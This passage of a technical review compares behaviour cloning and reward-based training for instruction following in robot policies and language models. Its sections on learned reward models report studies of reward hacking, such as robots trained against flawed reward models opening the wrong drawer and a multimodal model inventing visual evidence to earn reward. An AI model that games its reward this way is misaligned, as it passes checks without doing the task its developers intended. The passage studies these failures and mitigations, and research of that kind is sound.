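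Most of these tests also don't show whether the robot chose the right task. The most relevant one used a real robot and four vegetables, with 100 demonstrations of each in the same scene so that the image alone would not identify the task. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71. But Lian and colleagues report only success rates for this test, so some of the difference may come from better grasping.

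Chen and colleagues tested the diagnosis more directly by changing the training data. If a policy can memorise one movement per instruction, it should help to add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements. They mirrored LIBERO's scenes, replayed the mirrored movements and kept only the replays that succeeded. They also trained on each original and its mirrored counterpart in the same update. Average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%, mostly because of the new data. On a real robot arm, they compared two models trained on 400 demonstrations each. The one trained on varied layouts succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with objects in unfamiliar positions, while the other succeeded in 3.

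Mirroring scenes from front to back reduced success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. The main objects stayed in similar parts of the image, although the correct movement changed. Varying the movement helps only if the policy can detect from the image which movement the scene requires.

### Does reinforcement learning improve following?

All of these VLAs learned by behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning optimises the policy for completing the task, so it might be less likely to reward a robot for doing the wrong task. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods using OpenVLA and a simulated robot that puts objects into containers.

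The cloned version trained on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, and adding more did not improve it. The other version started with 140 demonstrations and then trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The simulator gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it successfully. This reward was programmed, so the experiment does not include the errors of a learned reward model.

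The two versions did about equally well in training conditions. On unseen objects and tables, the PPO version did 42.6% better. Liu and colleagues then divided the tests into three groups:

| Change at test time | Examples | PPO compared with cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | New tables, textures, image noise | About equal |
| Semantics | New objects, containers and wording | Moderately better |
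| Execution | New starting positions, an object that moves during the task | Much better |

The PPO policy executed tasks better because it had failed some grasps during training and learned to recover. The motion planner's demonstrations contain no failed grasps, so when a grasp failed, the cloned policy carried on as if it had succeeded.

The gain in semantics is mostly not evidence of better instruction following. If there is only one object on the table, the robot can pick it up without using its name. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice taught the policy a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object. In one example with an unfamiliar object, the cloned policy kept trying to grasp something it was already holding, which is a failure of execution although the test belongs to the semantics group.

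They also ran tests in which the robot had to pick the named object from two. PPO again did better with unfamiliar objects. This is their best evidence on instruction following, but they report success, not which object the robot reached for, so better grasping could again explain the difference. PPO also had extensive practice in the simulator, which the cloned policy lacked.

In principle, a correct reward may not improve instruction following. As in CoinRun, the training conditions may not distinguish the intended behaviour from a simpler one. If each scene always comes with the same task, a policy that ignores the instruction earns as much reward as one that follows it.

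Liu and colleagues' results therefore show that reward-based training can make a VLA better at execution, but they do not clearly show that it improves instruction following. They describe the two-object tasks as new test tasks, so the PPO policy probably did not practise with conflicting instructions in the same scene, and such practice may matter most. If half the requests in the cup kitchen were for the sponge, a policy that always moved the cup could earn at most half the reward. Cloning needs demonstrations of the sponge task to discourage that policy, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a correct reward for the sponge instruction, although the robot must then find the right behaviour by practice.

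## Learned reward models on unfamiliar tasks and under optimisation

A shared reward model receives an instruction, as a VLA does, so it can make a similar mistake by giving a high score to a robot that skilfully does the wrong task. Researchers can check for this by having the model score recorded attempts, and also by training a policy against the scores and seeing which task it does. Accurate scores on recordings don't guarantee a good policy, as in the theory section's look-alike example.

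### A reward model for one behaviour

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained a custom reward model for the video game *Bleeding Edge*. Players start on a small island, which an ideal player can cross in about ten seconds, and leave it by one of three jumppads that launch them onto different parts of the main map. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same jumppad. The agent received only the screen image and had to operate the full gamepad.

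Training had five stages:

1. A network learned by behaviour cloning from 9,875 hours of ordinary play. It reached a jumppad in 56% of 1,000 test runs, most often the middle one.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 successful crossings, 100 for each jumppad. It now reached a jumppad 89% of the time, but still used all three.
3. They recorded 1,000 of the agent's own runs, and a program compared them in pairs. Reaching the preferred jumppad beat reaching another, which beat reaching none, and faster runs beat slower ones of the same kind.
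4. A reward model learned to predict these preferences.
5. The agent practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, with the reward model scoring each complete run.

About 100 comparisons were enough for the reward model to predict over 90% of the preferences between new runs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many in less than an hour. Reusing the cloned agent's network to interpret the screen helped the reward model, and versions that used a random encoding instead did worse at every amount of data. After the fifth stage, the agent consistently reached the left jumppad.

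To train an agent to use the right jumppad, the researchers could keep the first two stages but needed new preferences, a new reward model and another day of practice. The agent reached the right jumppad only about 40% of the time, although the task looked just as easy. Only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's runs that ended there had begun on the right-hand side, so from half of the starting points the agent almost never did anything that the reward model could reinforce. The researchers fixed this by first cloning the 20% of recorded runs with the highest predicted reward, after which the agent learned to use the right jumppad within the same amount of practice.

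This is good evidence that a per-task reward model can make a cloned policy choose one behaviour out of several, with very little preference data. The test runs came from the same agent and island as the training data, so they don't show whether this would work in unfamiliar conditions. The program that labelled the preferences also made no mistakes, whereas a person would make some. The trouble with the right jumppad shows that a policy can fail for reasons other than its reward.

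### New starting points and goals

Szot and colleagues tested whether learned rewards transfer to new conditions. A simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a target point that changed between episodes. BC-IRL, their method from the theory section, learned a reward from 100 demonstrations with targets inside a 20 cm cube. The tests placed targets in wider cubes. For each cube, the researchers trained one fresh policy on the BC-IRL reward and another on a reward from AIRL, an adversarial method of inverse reinforcement learning. The cloned policy ran without further training.

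| Width of cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | BC-IRL's original policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 35% |

In the widest cube, which has about 21 times the volume of the original, the new policy trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 41 percentage points more often than the cloned policy, but it had also trained in the wider cube. BC-IRL's original policy, which had not, succeeded 48% of the time, so 28 of the 41 points came from retraining on the learned reward.

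Those 28 points depended on the quality of the reward as well as on practice. The policy trained on AIRL's reward also practised in the widest cube, but it did no better there than the cloned policy. These tests changed the target's position but not the kind of task, so they are closer to a new layout than to a new instruction.

### A shared reward model on tasks it was not trained on

In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model on new tasks in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a handle. The model takes a video $v$ and a written description $c$, and outputs a score $S(v, c)$. They trained it on 40 of the tasks, using about 1,600 videos of successes and 1,300 of failures. They produced the failures by randomly replacing many of the demonstrator's actions.

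One part of the training raises the score of each description with its own video compared with other videos. Another part adds a penalty whenever the score falls during a successful attempt:

$$\sum_t \max\big(0,\; S(v_{1:t}, c) - S(v_{1:t+1}, c)\big)$$

Here $v_{1:t}$ is the video up to frame $t$. A score that rises steadily gives the robot feedback long before it finishes the task.

The researchers mainly evaluated six of the ten tasks left out of training, because even policies trained on Meta-World's hand-designed rewards did not reliably solve the other four. They trained a separate policy for each task on a weighted sum of the learned score and a true success signal, which was 1 when the task was complete and 0 otherwise. A baseline policy received only the true signal. Alakuijala and colleagues report that the learned score raised average success by 34 percentage points, although their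 table shows averages of 72% with the score and 41% without it, a difference of 31 points. Policies trained with LOReL's reward model, which was fine-tuned on the same 40 tasks and combined with the same true signal, reached 59%.

The result is good evidence that the learned score speeds up learning on new tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model can specify a new task by itself, because the true signal always rewarded the right outcome, even if the learned score was higher for a different one. Producing that signal also requires a program for each task, which is part of the work that a shared reward model should remove.

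Another test used the score without the true signal. For each task left out of training, the researchers gave the model six possible movements, only one of them correct. The model gave the correct movement the highest score 80% of the time, compared with 36% for LOReL's model and 17% for a random choice. But the wrong movements went to random positions, so they were probably easier to reject than movements in which the robot handled the wrong object.

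The reward model helped much more when its training data came from the test environment. Over 25 Meta-World tasks, policies trained with only the true reward signal succeeded 58% of the time. Adding a reward model trained on videos of all 50 Meta-World tasks raised this to 78%, while one trained on 698,000 recordings from real robots raised it only to 63%.

### Scores on recordings from many robots

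More recent reward models learn from many robots. *RoboReward* trains two such models to rate a complete attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the paper creates failed and partly successful examples from successful recordings. A language model writes new instructions that the same video does not fully satisfy. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot, or a partly successful attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. Cutting a video short produces a near miss for the original instruction.

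The paper tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 such examples and real attempts, after people had checked the labels. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data, by 0.91. One point separates a perfect attempt from a near miss, so these are large errors for a reward. The ranking may be outdated, because the general-purpose models in it are from 2025 or earlier.

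The average error combines wrong instructions, shortened videos and real attempts, so it does not measure how often a model accepts a video of the wrong task. When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without the artificial failures, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 but hardly changed on the real attempts. This is indirect evidence that successes and a limited set of real failures did not teach the model to check the instruction carefully. Part of the benefit of training on artificial failures may be an artefact, though, because the same procedure created the failures for training and testing.

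Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, tested how reward models score videos paired with the wrong instructions. Their own model trained on over a million recordings, including many failures, and learned to give no reward when a video showed a different task from the one in the instruction. They then had each model score every combination of video and instruction from a sample of new recordings. Robometer gave matching pairs a larger share of its total reward than any other model they tested did.

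Another test measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using 976 recordings from three universities. The measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 and the larger RoboReward model 0.47. If there were no ties, Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly and RoboReward about 74%. Including failed attempts in the training data helped here too, as Robometer scored only 0.54 without them.

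*Robometer* also contains a useful comparison of general and specialised models. The researchers used RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections covering 16 tasks, and measured $\tau$ for three versions:

| Reward model | Kendall's $\tau$ on RoboFAC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vision-language model, fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.10 |
| Robometer, without fine-tuning | 0.44 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.80 |

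General reward training therefore helped more than specialised data alone, but combining the two worked much better than either. All three models cover many tasks, so the comparison does not include a model built for a single task, such as Jelley and colleagues' reward model for one jumppad.

Other tests give conflicting results on which general model is best. *TOPReward* (2026) uses an ordinary vision-language model with no reward training and takes the probability of a "yes" answer as evidence of success. In its own test on 279 robot attempts, the paper measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. TOPReward reached 0.94 or 0.97, depending on model size, and Robometer reached 0.93. In Liang and colleagues' ranking test, however, TOPReward scored a $\tau$ of only 0.13. The two studies used different recordings, and TOPReward's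 own test combined the answers to several prompts.

*Dream2Reward* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from successes alone. On four real-robot tasks, the model gave successful clips higher average scores with the right instruction than with a wrong one, though some individual clips may still have scored highly with the wrong instruction. The *FailBench* benchmark (2026) relies mainly on naturally occurring failures, which are harder to collect than relabelled successes but closer to what a reward model will have to judge in use.

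### From better scores to better policies

There is some evidence that more accurate scores lead to better policies. In three simulated tasks, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of the policy trained against it. The paper then fine-tuned a cloned policy on a real robot, with 20 test trials per task:

| Reward used for fine-tuning | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
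|---|---|---|
| None (the cloned policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the models' accuracy on the benchmark. These results also show how much a learned reward can improve a cloned policy that rarely succeeds in a new setting.

Liang and colleagues repeated this kind of test with the VLA $\pi_0$. Forty-five minutes of practice with Robometer's reward raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward's. They found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, a failure similar to those that counterfactual instructions exposed in VLAs. The system then ended the episode as a success, which reinforced the mistake.

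### When success and mistakes rise together

A rising success rate can hide this problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They started from a policy trained only by supervised learning and fine-tuned it with PPO against different rewards. The simulator recorded which drawer the robot had opened, but the reward models could not access this record. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task.

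| Reward used for fine-tuning | Success | Wrong-drawer failure | Successes as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 55% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 52% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 23.1% | 25.7% | 47% |
| The simulator's measure of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 66% |

Success rose with all three rewards, but the last column, which is closer to a measure of how well the robot follows the specification, fell slightly with both learned rewards. With those rewards, the robot got better at opening drawers but not at choosing the right one. With the simulator's reward, nearly all of the improvement came from opening the right drawer.

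The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Success rates rose with both rewards, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer and only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's reward.

A simulator's success check can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a bottle-shaking task that the simulator's checker counted as complete once the robot had lifted the bottle 3 cm. That kind of error is unlikely to explain the drawer result, because Luo and colleagues found the same effect with thresholds from 5 to 40 mm for how far the upper drawer had to move.

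### Why the reward model looked accurate

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.85, which suggests that it separates successes from failures well. But between successes and wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.54, hardly better than chance. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of each kind of failure. Only 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and Robometer scored successes above these about 91% of the time:

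$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The many easy cases therefore hid the one kind of failure that mattered. Robometer detected that the robot was opening a drawer but not which drawer the instruction meant. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

Mathematics explains why training increased both outcomes. Suppose an optimiser maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy produces each trajectory $\tau$ with probability

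$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so both outcomes should become more common. Wrong-drawer failures can increase even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than doing very little.

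A rough calculation gives results similar to the experiment's. If every attempt of a given kind had that kind's average score and $\beta$ were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%.

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to make predictions before training on another task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was in that position, and eliminated them when the right cube was there. Testing only the second layout would have suggested that the policy followed instructions extremely well, much as a VLA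 can pass a test if each object is in its usual place.

### When true success falls

In the drawer experiment, true success rose along with the score, so this was not overoptimisation in the strict sense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measures strict overoptimisation in language models.

The same thing can happen to robots. Luo and colleagues also trained a restricted version of the drawer policy with a different optimiser, which concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour. Most of the highest scores went to attempts with the wrong drawer, so these attempts dominated training and success fell in both runs. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy was trained to assemble a nut using only rewards from an off-the-shelf vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the vision-language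 model often signalled success too early. Outside robotics, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that earned a high reward for a correct answer about a chart while inventing the visual evidence for it.

These results are consistent with the correlation between accuracy and success in *RoboReward*, but they limit its use. A much better reward model will usually produce a better policy. A small advantage in average accuracy is less informative, because it may come from more accurate scores on failures that a policy is unlikely to imitate. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 theoretical result by Fluri and colleagues that a reward model with a low prediction error can still lead to a policy far from the best one.

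### Can engineers prevent it?

One remedy is to keep retraining the reward model during optimisation, so that it learns from the policy's new mistakes. Singh and colleagues' classifiers depended on such updates, and AGILE also trained its reward model alongside its policy. For a large general model, the difficulty is the amount of labelling. One of Luo and colleagues' training runs contains 5,040 attempts, and a learned reward is meant to avoid the work of labelling them all by hand. Singh and colleagues reduced this work by asking the user only about the states with the highest predicted success. States in which the robot has opened the wrong drawer would probably be among them, so a few answers might be enough. This is conjecture, because Luo and colleagues kept their reward models fixed during training.

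Using a success classifier trained beforehand on simulator labels as the reward raised success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. The right labels can therefore fix the problem if someone knows which failures to include.

Another response is to keep the policy close to the cloned one. Jelley and colleagues updated only the last layer of their agent and found that they did not need an additional penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. Staying close rules out behaviour that is absent from the data, such as action C in the theory section. However, the starting policy in the drawer experiment already opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every point they checked. A stronger penalty only slowed this increase, and it would also slow the improvement in success.

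Engineers can also train several reward models and give a high reward only when they agree. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation. An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes, but Robometer and RoboReward make the same one, perhaps partly because both started from versions of the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. RoboReward's average score was 0.95 both for successes and for wrong-drawer failures. The two models were scored separately rather than tested as an ensemble, but taking the lower of their scores would probably still reward the wrong drawer.

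Another approach compares scores for different instructions, much as counterfactual action guidance compares a VLA's actions with and without an instruction. Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for the instruction naming the wrong drawer from the score for the instruction naming the right one, but the difference was still higher for wrong-drawer failures than for successes.

They recommend checking the reward model before any optimisation. The engineer runs the starting policy 120 to 512 times, labels the wrong-object failures and compares their average score with that of the attempts these failures could replace. The check was correct in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of them it was made before training. It takes little work, but it only covers types of failure the engineer has thought of. It also requires some judgement about which attempts the failures could replace,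 which were all attempts on the drawer task but only the correct stacks on the stacking task.

If the check finds a problem, the researchers change the images that the reward model scores. After each simulated attempt, they return every object the instruction does not name to its starting position and render the images again. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction did not name, then looks as if nothing happened. Training on these scores gave 31.3% success and 16.0% wrong-drawer failures, almost the same as training on the simulator's own reward. On the stacking layout where Robometer had made the problem worse, the wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

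This works only where engineers can reset the scene, which in practice means training in simulation. The resulting policies also did well on the real arm, however. Resetting the scene also prevents the reward model from penalising side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the glass is upright again before the model scores the attempt.

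## Evidence from language models

Engineers train chat assistants with the same two methods. They can fine-tune a language model to imitate good answers, or train a reward model and optimise the language model against it. Generating text costs less than running robot trials, so researchers have been able to compare the methods under tighter control. Most of these comparisons measure overall answer quality, and only a few test whether the model still follows the prompt when the instructions change.

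### Prompts as specifications

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a language model on prompts $x$ paired with example answers $y$. It uses the cloning loss from the first section, treating each token as an action, the text so far as the state and the instruction in the prompt as the goal. The reward-based method scores complete answers with a reward model or a checking program, then uses reinforcement learning, often PPO, to train the language model to score higher.

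Evidence from language models applies only imperfectly to robots. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the dynamics never change, and language models can't show whether a reward can be reused when they do, as when a robot gets a new gripper. A prompt also mixes the specification with the starting state, as when a request for a summary includes the text to summarise. Pretraining has already exposed the model to a vast range of instructions, so it is hard to find an unfamiliar one, and fine-tuning can damage an existing ability to follow instructions. The reward model for a chat assistant is usually shared across all prompts. The closest equivalent to a per-task reward model is a program that checks answers to a single kind of puzzle.

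*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) falls between the two methods. It learns from pairs of answers, as a reward model does, but adjusts the policy directly. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy $\pi$ stays to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The term $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as a reward for the answer, so researchers call it an *implicit* reward model. Unlike cloning, DPO also learns from rejected answers, so its results apply only loosely to cloning.

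### Asking for a high score

*Goal-conditioned fine-tuning* adds a quality score to the prompt. The model trains on good and bad answers labelled with their scores, and the user then asks for a high score. This is hindsight relabelling with the score as the outcome. The result is closer to a return-conditioned policy than to GCBC, because the score specifies how well to do the task and the rest of the prompt specifies which task.

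An early version used preference pairs. Suppose a judge model gives two answers to the same prompt 9 and 8 out of 10. DPO receives only the ranking, so it pushes down the probability of the second answer although that answer is nearly as good. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, turn each pair into two. If the prompt asks for a score of 9, the first answer is the preferred one, and if it asks for 8, the second is. In general, the reward for answer $y$ under goal $g$ is

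$$R(x, y, g) = -\big(g - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the judge's score. They run DPO on the enlarged dataset and ask for a 10 at test time. Under assumptions that include some coverage of the best answers, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. They report that the method consistently improved DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto. Researchers call these instruction-following benchmarks, but a judge model rates the answers as a whole, so they mostly measure general quality.

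*Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) drops the pairs and uses only the cloning loss. Its simplest version divides the training answers into five equal bands by score, marks each answer with a token for its band, and prompts with the top band's token at test time. A policy trained this way converges on the average answer in that band. If the loss per answer is $\epsilon$ above its minimum, the expected score on the training prompts differs from the band's average by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, for scores between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the difference is at most 0.1.

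To exceed the average, they replace the bands with thresholds and write the goal in words, such as "a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80". Each answer is then a training example for every threshold it exceeds. They drop the thresholds below the median, which should leave only two with five equal bands.

The answers above the highest threshold are the same ones that made up the top band, so an ideal learner with unlimited data would gain nothing from the change. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute any improvement to how the network generalises across goals and prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to write non-toxic text and to write Python programs that are both correct and fast:

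| Training method | Highest toxicity in five responses | Programs that pass | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best quarter of answers | 0.139 | 72.3% | 0.563 |
| Goal is a score band | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Goal is a threshold in words | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 |
| Quark | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 |
| PPO | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 |

Conditioning on a band barely improved on SFT except in efficiency, while conditioning on a threshold improved on it on all three measures. The goals contributed to the improvement, since only 72.7% of programs passed when the researchers repeated the good answers just as often but left out the goals. DPO did worse than SFT on the programming task, at 67.5%.

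PPO still beat every method that learned from the fixed dataset, but it took 24.5 hours to train on the programming task, compared with 12.4 for threshold goals. Quark is also a form of goal-conditioned cloning, but it repeatedly generates new answers, scores them and trains on them. It came close to PPO on every measure and beat it on efficiency. Most of the gap between threshold goals and PPO may therefore come from training on new, scored answers rather than from the choice between cloning and optimising a reward.

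These experiments measure quality on a single scale. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored both the training data and the models' outputs, so the toxicity results may partly reflect classifier errors that the models learned to exploit. The main results also don't show that the model follows the number in the prompt, because the user always wants the highest score. Li and colleagues partially tested this by requesting scores 4% to 24% above the highest training threshold. Performance improved slightly at first, then declined. A stricter test would request several levels, including low ones, and check whether the answers matched them.

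### Why the extra step helps

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why training a reward model and then optimising it should beat fitting the policy directly when both use the same preference data. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and generating new answers and scoring them with that model adds none.

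Suppose people prefer summary X to summary Y 80% of the time. A reward model that fits this exactly scores X higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the optimiser maximises this reward plus a bonus for randomness, the best policy chooses each summary with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so it writes X four times as often as Y. Fitting the policy directly to the preferences makes its log-probabilities for X and Y differ by $\ln 4$, which gives the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards. They also prove that a method for learning from demonstrations that treats the demonstrated answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected can make the same average updates as SFT.

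In practice, the two methods gave different results. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. Offline DPO trained on the human preferences directly. The other method trained a reward model on the same preferences, used it to score 25 generated summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same optimiser, settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with the reward model was clearly better, and its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

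The experiments count against several explanations for the reward models' lead. If extra samples simply made optimisation easier, adding more posts should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference. If reward models were better at using varied data, their advantage should have disappeared when all the training summaries came from one model, but optimising the reward still improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same preferences. Both methods used the same penalty for moving away from the original model, so differences in how closely they stayed to it could not explain the lead either.

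The explanation that held up is that checking an answer is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model that scores routes needs to learn only that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that produces routes must learn the right direction in every square. With 100 squares and four directions, there are $4^{100}$ ways to assign a direction to each square. But if the walls are known and only the exit's location is unknown, there are just 100 possible rewards, each with its own set of best routes.

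Swamy and colleagues argue that networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so the reward model learns a simple checker. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple checker, while fitting a policy directly to the examples searches all policies. They prove that direct fitting would give the same policy if it could be restricted to this smaller set, but they know of no convenient way to restrict it other than training a reward model. The reward model's advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the examples alone would then determine the best policy.

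*Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) applies the argument to decision-making more broadly, covering robots as well as language models. The thesis also describes a limit of both methods. If a group of people prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can represent its preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. DPO has the same problem because it assumes an underlying reward exists.

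### Tasks where checking is no easier

If reward models help because checking an output is easier than writing one, they should stop helping when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first established that checking is easier for ordinary summaries. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better.

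The next experiment used summaries of only two words. With so few words to plan, writing a good summary is nearly the same problem as choosing one. Optimising the learned reward improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.

Another test used a more complicated checker, replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A perfect checker would have to store the reference summary for every post, and a policy with the same information could copy it. Optimising the learned reward did not improve the score, although there was still room to improve, since a second round of offline DPO raised it slightly.

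Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A two-word summary may leave little room for quality to vary. A reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so the one trained on ROUGE-L may have been too inaccurate to help. Repeating the test on a wider range of tasks and measuring each reward model's accuracy would be useful.

The comparison covers only general quality. Every prompt in the main experiments asks for a summary of a post, so the specification never changes, and the reward model is closer to a per-task model than to the shared reward model of a chat assistant. The result supports the claim that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy for one task, but it doesn't show that either would respond correctly to a new instruction.

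### Explicit and implicit rewards

DPO's implicit reward can also rank answers, so it can be compared directly with an ordinary, explicit reward model. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same model. The explicit one gives the whole summary a single score. The second adds up the policy's log-probabilities for each token. The third, DPO's, does the same but measures each log-probability relative to the starting model's.

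The explicit model predicted held-out human preferences best, followed by the sum of log-probabilities and then DPO's version. The researchers also had each model choose the best summary from a batch generated by a fine-tuned policy. The models' order stayed the same as the batches grew. The models were scoring answers unlike those in the preference data, so this tests generalisation to new answers, but not to new instructions. Swamy and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Lin and others also found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit one.

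The proposed explanation is that a model that sums token scores has to represent more than one that scores the whole answer. Each token's score must reflect how good the eventual answer is likely to be, which makes it a Q-value. Learning it is therefore as hard as learning the policy itself, even though both kinds of model start from the same network.

However, a better reward model does not guarantee a better assistant. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the EACL student workshop, compared PPO with three methods that need no separate reward model: DPO; KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. All four started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and trained on a mixture of general instructions and safety examples.

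A larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, judged whether each response was at least as good as a reference answer. On unfamiliar test sets, the ranking depended on what it was judging:

- *Factuality*: DPO and KTO held up best, and plain SFT worst.
- *Safety*: PPO and DPO led, while ORPO's performance dropped sharply on unfamiliar data.
- *Conciseness and proactivity*: PPO had the best balance between brief answers and offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request.

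DPO's lead over PPO on factuality is the reverse of the gap Swamy and colleagues found, though the two studies differ in their models, data and optimisers. LLaMA-7B dates from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

Most of these measurements concern general quality. Factuality is the closest to specification following, because for most prompts Janiak and colleagues define it as accuracy and completeness relative to the instruction. One of the unfamiliar test sets consists of instructions with several steps. But the factuality score doesn't distinguish responses that ignored part of the request from those that contained a wrong fact. The judge agreed with people on 77.6% of factuality comparisons, compared with 98.4% for safety and 63.2% for conciseness.

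Janiak and colleagues measure generalisation as the difference between the rate of winning or tying on familiar data and the rate on unfamiliar data. This difference can be misleading. It shrinks if the reference answers in the unfamiliar set are weaker, even though the model has not improved, and it is also small for a method that does badly on both sets.

### A rule that changes after training

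*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tests specification following more directly by changing a rule stated in the prompt. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model must combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In a navigation task called V-IRL, the model trains with compass directions such as "north" and must then use relative ones such as "left". These changes resemble a counterfactual instruction for a robot, because the habit learned in training now gives the wrong answer.

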